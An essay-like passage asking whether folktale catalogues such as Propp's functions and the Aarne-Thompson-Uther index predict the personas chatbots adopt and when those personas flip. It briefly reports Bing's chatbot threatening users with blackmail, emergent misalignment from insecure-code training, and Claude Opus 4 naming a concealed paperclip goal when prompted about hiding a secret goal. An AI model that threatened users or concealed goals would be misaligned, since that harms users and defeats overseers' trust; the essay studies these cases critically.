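# Do Folktale Structures Predict the Personas of Language Models?

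## Language models, characters and the folktale question

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and users tend to describe them in words they would use for a person, such as patient, eager to please or a little stiff. Sometimes a chatbot's manner changes sharply in the middle of a conversation, and users describe the change as though a different character had taken over.

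Folklorists have been sorting characters and plots for much longer. The Aarne-Thompson-Uther index (ATU) lists whole plots, or tale types. Stith Thompson's *Motif-Index of Folk-Literature* lists small recurring elements, or motifs, such as a room that nobody may enter. Vladimir Propp, working on Russian wonder tales, classified characters by what they do for the plot. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, a good deal of it stories, so one can ask whether the folklorists' catalogues predict which characters a model will play and when it will switch to an opposite one.

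### How a text predictor comes to have a character

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, it assigns a probability $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_n)$ to every token that could come next. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how software produces text by drawing one token from that distribution, adding it to the end of the passage and running the model again. Repeating these steps produces a whole conversation.

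The probabilities come from *pretraining*. Developers run the model over a huge body of text and repeatedly adjust its numerical parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. A model that has had only pretraining is called a *base model*.

None of this mentions characters. But consider what it takes to continue the following (invented) story:

> A miller hid his savings in the flour bin and told only his servant Tomas, who had been stealing eggs from him for years. While the miller was at market, Tomas moved the coins to the well. That night the miller heard thieves at the gate, and he ran to the

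The likely continuation is "flour bin", because the next words depend on what the miller believes, and he doesn't know the coins are in the well. Suppose the miller then asks Tomas where the money is. If Tomas has stolen eggs for years, he will probably lie. If that one clause instead said he had served the miller faithfully for years, moving the coins would start to look like a precaution, and he would probably explain what he did. A good predictor has to pick up what sort of person Tomas is from a few words and keep using that as the story continues.

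Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make the same point in *The Persona Selection Model*, using the example of a base model continuing an office story about a man who must decide whether to recommend a former colleague for a job he wants himself. They argue that continuing the story requires modelling what both people believe and want, and what the story's implied author intends. "Requires" may be slightly strong, since a program can get some of the way with word associations alone ("thief" and "lie" often appear together), but these will not get it very far with unfamiliar stories. The characters that a model learns to simulate are its *personas*, each a stable set of traits, values and style that the model expresses as if it were one speaker.

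Developers can turn a base model into a rudimentary chatbot simply by giving it a document laid out as a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, and letting it continue the assistant's lines. One early version, which Marks and colleagues describe, used fourteen sample conversations. The model is still predicting text, but the most plausible next lines in this document are those of someone helpful. Developers then use *post-training* to adjust the model's parameters again, rewarding good responses and discouraging bad ones. By the end of this process, according to *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators*, the chatbot persona has become the model's default identity. This default character is called the *Assistant*. It is distinct from the model, which can also write lines for Tomas, the miller, or a user.

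### Models as simulators

In *Janus Simulators*, Scott Alexander (2023) recalls that early writers on AI safety imagined three kinds of future system: agents that pursue a built-in goal, genies that carry out orders, and oracles that answer questions. In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, the pseudonymous researcher janus argued that language models fit none of these categories well. In janus's view, a model is a simulator, and it simulates the characters in its text. It need not share their goals, just as a novelist need not share the goals of a murderer in the novel.

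Shanahan and colleagues put this more cautiously, in terms of role-play, and illustrate it with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it some yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. Each answer narrowed the range of possible objects, but the model had not chosen one in advance. Shanahan and colleagues think character works the same way, with the model holding a distribution over possible speakers that the conversation keeps reshaping.

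In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot reported that it had threatened them with blackmail or professed its love. Shanahan and colleagues explain this behaviour by pointing to familiar plots. Love triangles are common in fiction, as are AI systems that attack people to protect themselves, so with the right prompting a chatbot will play the rejected lover or the dangerous AI. They write that training text supplies "a vast repertoire of archetypes and a rich trove of narrative structure".

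They cite Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), which had already made an explicit link to narrative theory. It gives a definition that Nardo marks as half-joking: "A large language model is a structural narratologist." Narratology is the systematic study of narrative, and its classical, structuralist form looks beneath individual stories for deep structures: recurring patterns, functions and roles (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*). Nardo's serious point is that anyone who meets the dog-loving couple at the start of *101 Dalmatians* can guess that a character who hates dogs will appear, and a model trained on so many books should be able to guess it too. Nardo used this idea as one of three explanations for why training a chatbot to have a trait might make it easier to tip the chatbot into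 the opposite one.

It is plausible that a model has learned regularities of plot, but harder to show that those regularities also govern the Assistant's own lines, for example in a conversation about a tax return. A further complication is that janus developed the simulator view for base models and, according to *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators*, had to start again once chat models arrived.

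### The hypothesis, premise by premise

If the folklorists' catalogues are to predict personas through the stories that models learn from, something like the following has to hold:

1. The catalogues capture real regularities in stories, and not just the habits of the people who compiled them.
2. Language models learn those regularities in pretraining.
3. The Assistant comes from the same stock of characters that the model learned from stories and other text.
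4. Story roles therefore constrain which persona appears, and what it turns into when it changes.

The argument depends on all four premises, so doubts about them accumulate. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, should give all four together about a 41% chance ($0.8^4 \approx 0.41$).

Whether the regularities are real is partly a matter of judgement. Thompson defined a motif as the smallest piece of a story that can survive as tellers hand it down, and held that it had to be strikingly unusual to survive. Alyami and Finlayson (2026) quote this definition in *Automated Motif Indexing on the Arabian Nights* and point out that folklorists can differ over what is striking enough to list. Even so, there is evidence that the catalogues capture real patterns. *Large language models for folktale type automation based on motifs* (2025) used a language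 model to look for motifs in variants of *Cinderella*, and found that it could detect recurring ones well enough to help sort tales into types. The paper also found that the existing list of motifs was often too specific to cover the ways the tale varies. So the catalogue may well describe real regularities but divide them in the wrong places.

Few people would dispute that models learn a lot about stories in pretraining. It is less clear how that learning shapes what they later write, and Liu and colleagues list the effect of pretraining on narrative among the topics that still need research.

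The common stock of characters is very large, which weakens the third premise as support for a theory about folktales. Shanahan and colleagues mention novels, screenplays, biographies, interview transcripts and newspaper articles, and Marks and colleagues add real and fictional AI systems. The Assistant could come from this stock and still resemble help-desk staff and patient forum moderators much more than any character in the Brothers Grimm.

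The main difficulty is getting from story roles to personas. A story role, such as villain, helper or false hero, is a set of acts that a character performs for the plot, while a trait profile describes what the character is like. A sly, patient servant who is good at hiding things is a villain if the miller he deceives is the hero, but he can be the hero if the miller is an ogre who starves his servants. Folktales have many heroes like this. For roles to constrain personas, roles and traits must correlate closely enough in the training text that one predicts the other. The conversation must also have enough of a plot for the Assistant to hold a role in it, and it is not obvious that a request for a soup recipe does.

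### Three things "predict" could mean

People who say that folktale structure predicts personas may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The weakest reading, *labelling*, is that the catalogues supply useful labels. If so, two researchers with the same transcripts and the same list of roles would mostly agree on who is the trickster, and the labels would group together behaviour that belongs together. Breen (2026), in *The Mathematical Collective Unconscious*, provides a recent example, using Carl Jung's archetypes instead of a folklorist's catalogue. Breen wrote one-sentence definitions of the Hero, the Mentor, the Shadow and the Trickster, and had GPT-4o write 1,000 short passages, 250 for each figure. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, then matched each passage to the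 nearest definition. It chose the right figure 79% of the time in English and 44% of the time in Hindi, while random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The pattern was weaker outside stories, with an average similarity to the Hero definition of 0.260 for stories and 0.102 for technical reports.

These labels do distinguish passages, but the 79% is less impressive than it sounds because one model wrote the passages to fit the same categories that another then recovered. Breen also had GPT-4o write fifty stories with no archetype specified, then divided each story's resemblance among the four archetypes and, for comparison, an "Accountant". The Mentor had the highest share at 20.8% and the Accountant the lowest at 18.7%, while an even split would give 20% each. Breen takes this as a sign that archetypes may constrain what the model writes, but the difference is tiny, though statistically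 significant. None of the experiments examined a chatbot's persona.

On the *frequency* reading, the more common a figure is in the catalogue, or in the training text, the more common the matching persona will be. If a tenth of the characters in tales are tricksters, perhaps a tenth of the personas that a base model produces will be tricksters too. The catalogues are a poor source for such numbers. Antti Aarne's original tale-type index of 1910 drew on about 25,000 Finnish texts, 850 Norwegian ones and 210 tales from the Grimms, according to Strange Horizons, a magazine of speculative fiction. About 96% of those texts were Finnish. Indexes also list kinds without counting how often each occurs. The folklorist Hasan El-Shamy's index of the *Arabian Nights* gives twelve places for the motif "viper", but Alyami and Finlayson report that the motif or its sub-motifs appear in at least 175. Counting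 figures directly in the training text would avoid both problems, but then the prediction would come from the training text, and the catalogue would again only supply labels.

The *intervention* reading is the most demanding and would matter most to model builders. On this reading, changing story structure in the training text changes personas in the way the catalogue implies. A researcher could pretrain two copies of a model on text that is identical except for one set of tales. In one copy's tales, a ban on opening a chest leads someone to open it, as bans in folktales usually do; in the other's, everyone leaves the chest alone. If plot structure shapes personas, the two Assistants should later treat rules differently. Even then, the plot might not be the cause, since tales full of disobedient servants might make the Assistant disobedient simply because it resembles the servants. A clean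 test would keep the characters' traits the same and vary only which events lead to which.

### Why a large catalogue fits almost anything

Thompson's index contains 46,248 motifs and sub-motifs, so someone who reads a strange chatbot conversation and then searches the index for a similar motif has many chances to find one.

Suppose, for example, that each motif has a 1 in 100 chance of seeming to fit a given conversation by accident. If a researcher names one motif beforehand, it will seem to fit by accident 1% of the time. If the researcher can choose from 20 motifs afterwards, the chance that at least one seems to fit is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. With 300 motifs, the chance is 95%. With the full index, about 460 motifs will seem to fit.

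A 1 in 100 chance of a match for each motif may be too high, because motifs can be very specific (El-Shamy's index has one for a viper with a human face). At 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one match in the full index is still 99%. At 1 in 100,000, it falls to 37%, but a researcher who may combine two motifs has just over a billion pairs to try. These calculations treat the motifs as independent, which they are not, so the exact percentages would change.

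What makes an observation evidence for a hypothesis is how much likelier it is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

$$\frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{hypothesis true})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{hypothesis false})}$$

When a match of some kind is practically certain whether or not the hypothesis is true, this ratio is about 1 and the match is not evidence for the hypothesis. The same motif in the same conversation could be very strong evidence if the researcher had named that motif in advance. For example, if it had a 1 in 5 chance of appearing under the hypothesis and a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing by accident, the ratio would be 2,000.

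A shorter list helps only if its entries are precise. In 1934 Lord Raglan published 22 features that recur in the lives of legendary heroes, such as a royal mother and an attempt on the hero's life at birth. The writer Richard Carrier later treated a high score as a sign that a person never existed, arguing that no historical figure from the ancient Mediterranean scored above half. Gregor and Hansen (2024), in *Mytho-Historical Heroes*, scored such figures by the standards that Raglan and Carrier had actually applied to their own heroes, and found 33 historical people with at least 12 of the 22 points. Those standards were so loose that Raglan gave Joseph the point for attempted murder "at birth" because his brothers plotted against him when he was 17. Scholars have given Jesus anything from 4 points to 20, and Mithridates of Pontus either 10 or the full 22. The folklorist Francis Lee Utley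 had already made the same point in a satire that showed how well Abraham Lincoln fits the list.

If the 22 points were independent, a strict scorer who grants each point a quarter of the time would give at least 12 points to about 3 lives in 1,000, while a lenient scorer who grants each point half the time would do so for 42 in 100. Chatbot transcripts leave at least as much room for leniency as ancient biographies do, and the categories "helper" and "trickster" are no more precise than "attempt on his life".

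### What would count as success

Before anyone looks at the transcripts, a catalogue's users would have to write down which entries correspond to which observable behaviour and how to score doubtful cases. The catalogue's forecasts would then have to beat those of simpler alternatives under the same restriction.

One rival explanation is trait similarity, which makes no use of plot. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would give a response that training rewards. Training should then make the Assistant more like that character. They apply this to emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in general. They reason that someone who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious in other ways.

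Another is modern fiction about AI. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, using a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips, a stock example in stories of AI takeover. They think it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that particular goal. The episode fits the old tale of the magic mill that will not stop grinding salt fairly well, but nobody would have predicted paperclips from the tale alone.

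Post-training supports the simple forecast that the Assistant will keep the persona its developers trained. If the persona changes in 20 conversations out of 1,000, a forecaster who never predicts a change will be right 98% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence about folktales, and a test has to check whether the catalogue identifies those 20 conversations and predicts what the persona becomes in them.

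Trait similarity and story roles often lead to the same prediction, since villains in stories tend to be nasty. To separate the two, a researcher could write two versions of a long conversation. What the Assistant says would be equally sly and equally helpful in both, but the events would make it a loyal helper in one version and a false helper in the other. Trait similarity predicts that the same persona will continue in both versions, while the catalogue predicts that only the false helper will turn on the user.

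## What the catalogues of folktales record

Thompson's index sorts story elements, the ATU sorts plots, and Propp's work sorts acts. None of them was designed to list personalities, so anyone who wants to predict a chatbot's persona from them has to infer what a character is like from elements, plots or acts.

### Motifs and tale types

Thompson published the *Motif-Index* between 1932 and 1936 and enlarged it between 1955 and 1958, according to Wikipedia's *Motif-Index of Folk-Literature*. Each motif has a letter for its subject and a number for its place within that subject. For example, A is mythology, C is taboo, J is the wise and the foolish, and K is deception. Uther (2024), in *Introduction to the Revised and Supplemented Edition*, explains that a motif can be a statement about an actor, an object or an incident, or all three at once, as when a woman uses a magic gift to change her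 situation. The forbidden chamber (C611) combines a place with a rule, and the robber bridegroom (K1916) combines a kind of man with what he does.

Thompson arranged the taboos in class C by what they forbid, such as eating, looking, speaking or touching, and used the last hundred numbers for the punishments for breaking them. The class has no division for taboos that people keep, presumably because a tale in which nobody breaks the taboo would have little plot.

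Class K is more useful for studying a chatbot that turns nasty. The *Motif Index of German Secular Narratives*, which applies Thompson's scheme to medieval German literature, lists divisions that include deception by disguise or illusion (K1800–1899), impostures (K1900–1999), hypocrites (K2000–2099), and villains and traitors (K2200–2299). But class K also covers contests won and escapes made by deception, and in many of those stories the audience sides with the deceiver. A character who lies could belong almost anywhere in the class.

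*Motif-index of folk-literature* (Thompson, 1955) gives traits of character their own class, W, with kindness among the favourable traits and greed among the unfavourable. It does not record which traits go with which acts. A character's social position does not determine their traits either. The class on society has headings for kings, rich men, beggars and slaves, but a beggar may turn out to be a saint or a thief.

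Thompson also revised Aarne's list of tale types, in 1928 and 1961, and Hans-Jörg Uther rewrote all the descriptions for the 2004 edition, which he updated in 2024. Each entry in the ATU has a number, a title and a plot summary that gives the most important motif numbers where the motifs occur. It also lists other types that tellers often combine with this one, and the regions where collectors have found it. Numbers 300 to 749 are tales of magic, and numbers 850 to 999 are "romantic tales", though some of these have little romance in them. Uther includes a type only if it has been found among at least three ethnic groups or over a long period. He leaves out the number of variants from each region because the regional catalogues counted them by different rules.

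A tale type allows stronger predictions than a motif does, because someone who recognises the opening of a type can look up how it usually ends. But Uther warns that a type description shows the changing elements of a tale's structure, not its meanings. It also doesn't provide a trait profile for every character.

### Propp's functions and roles

*Morphology of the Folktale* (Propp, 1968; first published in Russian in 1928) begins with four incidents. A tsar gives a hero an eagle, which carries him to another kingdom. An old man gives a hero a horse, which does the same. A sorcerer gives Ivan a little boat, and a princess gives Ivan a ring from which young men appear and carry him away. The givers and gifts differ, but in each case someone gives the hero a means of travel that takes him where he needs to go.

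Propp calls such a constant a *function*, and defines it as a character's act considered for what it means to the course of the action. The qualification matters, because the same act can be two different functions. If a father gives his son a hundred roubles and the son buys a wise cat with them, the money gets the plot going. If a hero receives money for his bravery and the tale stops there, the money is his reward. Propp makes four claims about functions in fairy tales:

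1. They are the stable elements of a tale, whoever performs them and however they do it.
2. There is a limited number of them.
3. They always come in the same order.
4. All fairy tales have the same type of structure.

Propp found 31 functions. Few tales contain them all, but he held that leaving some out does not change the order of the rest. In the table below, the first three groups follow his own divisions and the last two are for convenience.

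| Part of the tale | Functions, in order |
|---|---|
| Preparation | 1 absence from home; 2 interdiction; 3 violation; 4 the villain's reconnaissance; 5 delivery of information to the villain; 6 trickery; 7 the victim's complicity |
| Complication | 8 villainy, or a lack of something; 9 a call or dispatch; 10 the decision to act; 11 departure |
| Meeting with the donor | 12 the donor's test; 13 the hero's reaction; 14 receipt of a magical agent |
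| Struggle and return | 15 transfer to the place of the search; 16 struggle; 17 branding of the hero; 18 victory; 19 end of the misfortune or lack; 20 return; 21 pursuit; 22 rescue |
| Recognition | 23 unrecognised arrival; 24 a false hero's claims; 25 difficult task; 26 solution; 27 recognition; 28 exposure; 29 the hero's new appearance; 30 punishment; 31 wedding |

Propp then asks who performs these acts, and finds that they fall into seven bundles, or "spheres of action". These are his story roles.

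| Role | Acts that define it |
|---|---|
| Villain | Does the harm, fights the hero, pursues the hero |
| Donor | Tests the hero, provides the magical agent |
| Helper | Transports the hero, ends the misfortune, rescues, solves tasks, changes the hero's appearance |
| Princess and her father | Set tasks, brand and recognise the hero, expose the false hero, punish, marry |
| Dispatcher | Sends the hero out |
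| Hero | Sets out on a search, reacts to the donor, marries |
| False hero | Sets out on a search, reacts to the donor, makes false claims |

The hero and the false hero begin with the same acts, so these definitions give no way to tell them apart until the false hero claims someone else's deed as his own.

Several characters can share a role, and one character can have several roles. A role also specifies almost nothing of what people normally mean by character. Propp treats age, sex, status and appearance as variables, and he says motives are among the least stable elements of a tale. A stepmother may drive a child out from hatred, while brothers may do it over an inheritance. A wicked tsar may send Ivan on a dangerous errand to get rid of him, or Ivan's father may send him because the father is ill, but the search that follows has the same structure.

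Propp's definitions of functions deliberately exclude character traits, so a catalogue of functions does not record personalities. Researchers would have to measure separately how closely traits go with roles.

A. J. Greimas, a linguist who reworked Propp's scheme in the 1960s, reduced the seven roles to six *actants*, or positions in a plot, in three pairs. A subject wants an object, a sender directs it to a receiver, and a helper and an opponent affect whether the subject gets the object. Greimas's helper includes Propp's donor, and his opponent includes both the villain and the false hero. His helper therefore has a direct opposite, unlike Propp's. The roles are also broad enough that a storm or the hero's own laziness could be the opponent.

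### One tale in three catalogues

ATU 955, *The Robber Bridegroom*, is a good test because it is about a charming man who turns out to be a murderer. Refsum (2025) retells the best-known Norwegian version in *“The Sweetheart in the Forest” and the Synthetic Storytellers*. A rich and handsome man courts a young woman and invites her to his house, promising to mark the way with peas. He scatters them a day early, so she arrives while he is out. A caged bird tells her to be bold, but not too bold. She goes on through the rooms and finds buckets of blood, then the skeletons of murdered women.

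The heroine hides under the bed, as the bird advised. The suitor comes in with another young woman, cuts off her finger to get at a ring, and kills her. The finger rolls under the bed, and the heroine keeps it. The suitor tells a little boy to look for it. The boy finds the heroine but says nothing, and later tells her when it is safe to run.

Her father invites the suitor to what is effectively an engagement party. There she describes everything she saw as if she had dreamt it. At first the suitor agrees that this sounds like his house. When she mentions the blood, he protests that his house is nothing like that, and she shows the finger. The guests kill him and burn down the house.

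The ATU lists "The Robber Bridegroom" as a single entry among the romantic tales, because its plot doesn't depend on anything supernatural. The related tale of Bluebeard, who forbids his wife to open a room full of murdered wives, has a separate number, ATU 312. Thompson's index lists the parts of "The Robber Bridegroom" separately. The suitor is under impostures, at K1916, and the finger that proves the crime is in a distant section, among the tokens of recognition.

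Propp's scheme fits some parts very well. The suitor's courtship is trickery (6) and the heroine's visit is complicity (7). Propp says exposure (28) most often takes the form of a story. In one version, as at the engagement party, someone recounts all the events as a tale while the villain listens, and the villain gives himself away by expressing disapproval.

Other parts fit only loosely. The murder is villainy (8), but Propp's villain harms a member of the hero's family, and this victim is a stranger. The heroine acquires the finger by chance, as heroes sometimes acquire a magical agent (14), but the finger is evidence and has no powers. The boy's rescue comes before the heroine's journey home, although Propp puts rescue after return, and there is no wedding. We should expect some looseness, because Propp's study covered only types 300 to 749.

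Refsum compares nine Norwegian variants that illustrate what Propp meant by constants and variables. One gives the suitor a name, Stefalun, and an address by the post road. In another, he is one of the mythical underground people and vanishes when the heroine exposes him. The helper is usually an old housekeeper rather than a boy, and the talking bird appears in only two of the nine. In all nine, the heroine visits her betrothed, sees the murder from hiding, leaves with the finger and traps him with it.

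The suitor is a murderer throughout, even when he is being charming. The helper is the character whose loyalty is in doubt. The boy works for the suitor and has direct orders to find the finger, and the old woman in other variants is the suitor's housekeeper. Both secretly act against their employer to save his intended victim. Propp would classify each simply as a helper, regardless of why they took the risk.

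### From story roles to forecasts about a chatbot

Refsum uses the ATU to study the tales that chatbots tell, not the personas they take on. The forecasts below extrapolate from Propp's roles to those personas, so it is worth checking how much of each forecast Propp's text supports.

If the user is the hero, the tale begins with something the user lacks, such as a letter to a landlord or working code. A lack can begin a tale just as a villainy can (8). The Assistant is then closest to the helper, who solves difficult tasks (26), or the donor, who hands over the means to solve them (14). Propp remarks that once the helper gets to work the hero "outwardly loses all significance", and something similar can happen to a user when a chatbot writes their code.

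This part of the mapping is natural but predicts very little about persona. Propp counts a flying carpet and a flying horse as equivalent, since both get the hero to the princess, and he concludes that a magical object is a form of magical helper. In his material, though, only the horse can perform all five of the helper's functions. Propp does mention prophetic wisdom as a typical attribute of helpers, so perhaps a helpful persona should also be knowledgeable, but people would probably guess that about a chatbot without having read any folktales.

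The donor role gives a more distinctive prediction, because donors test people. In many tales the donor greets the hero and asks questions. A polite hero gets a horse or a sabre, while a rude one gets nothing or is punished. Propp lists heroes whom the offended party freezes, devours or throws under a stone. An Assistant in the donor's role should therefore help or refuse depending on how the user treats it, whereas a helper in the strict sense should help regardless. An experimenter could distinguish the two roles by varying only the user's manners, though any difference might also come from ordinary conversations in the training text, where people are less forthcoming with those who insult them.

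#### Disguise and conversion

None of Propp's 31 functions is a character changing sides. Villains disguise themselves (function 6), as when a dragon becomes a golden goat or a handsome youth, a witch passes for a sweet old lady, or a thief pretends to be a beggarwoman. The false hero makes unfounded claims (24), and someone exposes him (28). The hero also gets a new appearance (29) but keeps his allegiance. So if story roles govern an Assistant that turns on its user, the turn should reveal a villain who was there all along.

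*Archtypology of the Figural Antagonist in Classical Fairy Tales* (Čechová, 2024) supports this for villains. They often deceive the hero into taking them for a friend, helper or donor. Čechová holds that, by the rules of the genre, supernatural monsters feel no remorse and nobody can redeem them. Human villains have more ordinary motives, such as greed and jealousy. Čechová also quotes an Indian story in which the serpent Kaliya humbly submits to Krishna after a beating, so monsters are not uniform across all kinds of story.

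Propp's own text contains more awkward cases, in which characters change sides. A villainy or lack starts what he calls a *move*, and a tale can have several. A character can play one role in the first move and another in the second, as with a devil who begins as a helper and comes back as a villain. Elsewhere, a princess steals the hero's magical agent after he has won her, and often after they have married. Propp does not say that the devil was pretending to help, so some changes of side happen without disguise, when one problem ends and another begins.

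Propp's list has no function for conversion partly because he recorded what characters do, not what they want or feel. If a villain sincerely repented and then rescued the hero, Propp would record the villainy and the rescue but not the repentance. This is another reason not to draw much from the missing function.

One of Propp's readings also makes the tales look starker than they are. He writes that Ivan recognises a lioness as a dragon and kills her. Louis Wagner, who revised the English translation, checked the tale and found that Ivan only threatens her. She surrenders, though she doesn't reform, and spits out the brother she has swallowed. The brother is revived and the lioness is pardoned.

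This leaves a weaker forecast, that within a single problem an apparent change of side should more often be disguise than conversion. The distinction would matter in a transcript, because a disguised villain's kindness serves the later harm, as when a witch imitates a mother's voice to lure her son, whereas a convert's earlier kindness need not. Strictly speaking, a disguised villain hasn't flipped, because the values were bad throughout and only the behaviour changed.

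#### Who breaks the rule

In Propp's tales, the rule-breaker is usually the hero or someone in the hero's family, rather than the villain. Somebody gives them an interdiction (2), such as "You dare not look into this closet", or a mother tells her daughter to look after her little brother and stay in the yard. In *The Swan-Geese*, which Propp analyses line by line, the daughter runs off to play, the geese carry her brother away, and she becomes the heroine who goes to fetch him back. Propp brings in the villain only after the violation.

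If this pattern carries over to chatbots, an Assistant that receives a prohibition is in the position of the hero or the hero's family, even if it is the user's helper in every other respect. Many of the standing instructions developers give it are prohibitions. Breaking one should then make the Assistant foolish or unlucky, and perhaps anxious to put things right, but not malicious.

Propp says that tale characters *always* break interdictions, and some writers on language models have built on the idea that a rule leads to its own violation. But Propp adds that characters also always accept deceitful proposals, and that an order can serve the same function as an interdiction. In his tales, children who obey an order to go into the forest meet the same trouble as children who disobey an order to stay out of it. This makes his account less useful for forecasting disobedience, because a forecaster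 could cite it whether they expected the Assistant to obey or disobey.

### Baba Yaga as a hard case

Baba Yaga, the witch of Russian tales, has a bony leg and a nose that has grown to the ceiling. She flies in a mortar and lives in a hut that turns on chicken legs. Her persona is one of the most recognisable in folklore, but it does not determine her role in a tale.

Propp assigns roles according to what characters do in a tale, so witches can have different roles. A witch who tests and rewards a stepdaughter is a donor, as are witches who set the hero to guard a herd of mares and reward him with a horse. Another witch kidnaps a boy and tries to put him in her oven, which makes her a villain, but Propp also calls her a hostile donor because the boy steals a magic kerchief from her. When the inhabitant of a forest hut fights Ivan and runs away, Ivan follows her tracks to the other world.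 Propp counts her as a helper for showing him the way, although she was trying to escape from him.

Someone who knew only that a chatbot had taken on the persona of Baba Yaga could not predict whether it would help. Nor could they tell from a character's role as a donor whether she is a kindly old woman or a cannibal. Čechová describes the relation between Baba Yaga and Vasilisa, the heroine of a famous Russian tale, as a "potential conflict", in which both characters know they may clash and this creates the story's tension.

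The hero's conduct is a better guide to how a donor will act. A donor who rewards the polite sister and punishes the rude one is applying the same rule to both. An observer who saw only the two visits might conclude that her values had changed, and could make the same mistake about a chatbot that is generous in one conversation and cold in the next.

Baba Yaga also illustrates a circularity in Propp's method. In one tale Ivan has to pick the best colt from a herd of identical ones, and in another he has to pick his bride from twelve identical maidens. Propp classes the first as a donor's test (12), because Ivan gets a horse, and the second as a difficult task (25), because he gets a wife. Defining a function by its consequences is sensible for someone analysing a finished tale, but a forecaster needs to know the role before the consequences happen. If the witch with the oven is a donor when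 the boy leaves with a kerchief and simply a villain when he doesn't, calling her a donor cannot help anyone predict what he will leave with.

Assigning functions from the opening alone, then checking whether Propp's order predicts the rest, avoids this problem. The American folklorist Alan Dundes proposed such a test for children in his introduction to the 1968 edition. An experimenter would tell a child the first few functions of an invented fairy tale, ask for an ending, and check it against the remaining functions. The same procedure would work for a language model. It would also work for comparing a loyal helper with a false one, provided that the events before the ending established which was which. Under Propp's definitions they might not, because the false hero behaves like a hero until he makes his claim.

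### Criticisms of the catalogues

Dundes did much to spread Propp's ideas and persistently criticized the two indexes. He objected that their entries overlap, they have large gaps, and their compilers censored sexual material. Yet he accepted that folklorists could not do without them. Art and Popular Culture's *Aarne–Thompson–Uther Index* quotes his view that identifying tales by number had become "an international sine qua non among bona fide folklorists".

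Thompson's units overlap because he counted actors, objects and incidents all as motifs, and most incidents contain an actor. One episode can therefore have several numbers, and someone counting matches between the index and a chatbot transcript could easily count the same resemblance three times. *Kas folklooris on üldse motiive?*, an Estonian essay whose title means "Does folklore have motifs at all?", reports that Melville Jacobs mocked the "so-called motif" in his 1964 presidential address to the American Folklore Society. In his reply, Uther concedes that the boundary between a motif and a type is not distinct, and he calls the old hope for a system as exact as biological classification "wishful thinking". He keeps both terms because they are useful for describing how a large number of tales relate to one another.

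Uther was able to do more about censorship and gaps. The older index had labelled some tales only as "obscene", so he described their sexual content. He corrected summaries that focused only on the male characters, merged duplicate entries and added more than 250 types in 2004. But the 2024 edition is still based on a taxonomy for northern European tales, and Uther accepts that separate systems have worked better for Africa, Asia and the Americas.

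Editors also shaped the collections before anyone indexed them. *The Sweetheart in the Forest* did not appear in print until 1871, decades after Jørgen Moe had met the woman who told it. Refsum suggests that the delay may have been due to the tale's violence or to Moe's suspicion that she had drawn on books. *Censorship in Folklore* (Ashliman, 1997) reports that some folklorists argue no true folktale is fit for print, because writing it down loses the teller's voice and gestures and the exchange with listeners. This loss may matter less for a forecast about language models than for folklore, because the models also learn from text, and a performance that nobody wrote down cannot have influenced them directly. A mismatch between the tales in the index and those that people have reprinted, adapted and discussed online would matter more.

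The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss made the objection that bears most directly on personas. In a 1960 essay, he credited Propp with anticipating much of what structural analysts had worked out for themselves around 1950. He says they will be astonished to find in Propp whole phrases they know they did not take from him, according to the text printed in *Morfologia basmului*, a Romanian edition of Propp. But he thought Propp had separated form from content and then discarded the content. For Lévi-Strauss it matters whether a character is a king or a shepherdess, because such attributes carry meaning through their contrasts with one another. A scheme that treats them as interchangeable can describe what all tales have in common but cannot explain why they differ.

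If he is right, Propp threw away the part of the tale that a theory of personas most needs. Propp's defenders can fairly reply that he devoted a chapter to attributes, called their study highly important, described tables he had made of them, and set the subject aside as a separate investigation. Meletinsky (1974), in *Structural-Typological Study of Folktales*, suggests that critics dismissed Propp's book as formalistic because it was ahead of its time. Dundes adds that other people can repeat an analysis like Propp's, which follows the order of events in the text. He found Lévi-Strauss's method, which rearranges a story into underlying oppositions such as life and death, more speculative and harder to repeat. That is a good reason to prefer Propp's method for a forecast that somebody has to score, but it still leaves out the attributes.

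Propp's 31 functions come from 100 tales in one Russian collection, Alexander Afanasyev's. Propp defended this sample size by arguing that an investigator can stop when further tales yield no new functions, and he said he had reached that point. The rule is reasonable for fairy tales of the kind Afanasyev collected, but it doesn't show that the functions apply to jokes, legends, novels or emails, and Propp claimed to describe only the fairy tale.

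Dundes cites later studies of African and Native American tales as signs that parts of the scheme hold across cultures. He also points out that the end of the *Odyssey* closely resembles functions 23 to 31. Odysseus comes home unrecognised, passes a test with a bow and punishes the suitors making claims on his wife. Dundes expected the scheme to help with novels, films, comic strips and television plots. These are much closer to a language model's training text than Afanasyev's tales are, but in 1968 Dundes was only proposing this research. The resemblance to one epic also does not establish how often the pattern occurs.

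## Recognising and producing folktale structure by computer

To score Dundes's test, a reader has to decide which of Propp's functions appear in the ending that a child or a language model gives a tale, and two readers may decide differently. Claims that a model can recognise a donor or a villainy face the same problem, because researchers check the model's labels against labels that people chose. If people can't agree on those labels, a model's score against them is weak evidence of what it can recognise.

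### How well people agree

In *Objectivity and reproducibility of Proppian narrative annotations* (2012), Bod, Fisseni and colleagues gave nine students in Amsterdam a 45-minute introduction to Propp's system and asked them to find the roles and functions in Russian tales. For each of three tales, no two students produced the same list of functions. Their lists were about twice as long as Propp's, partly because Propp left the preparatory functions out of his.

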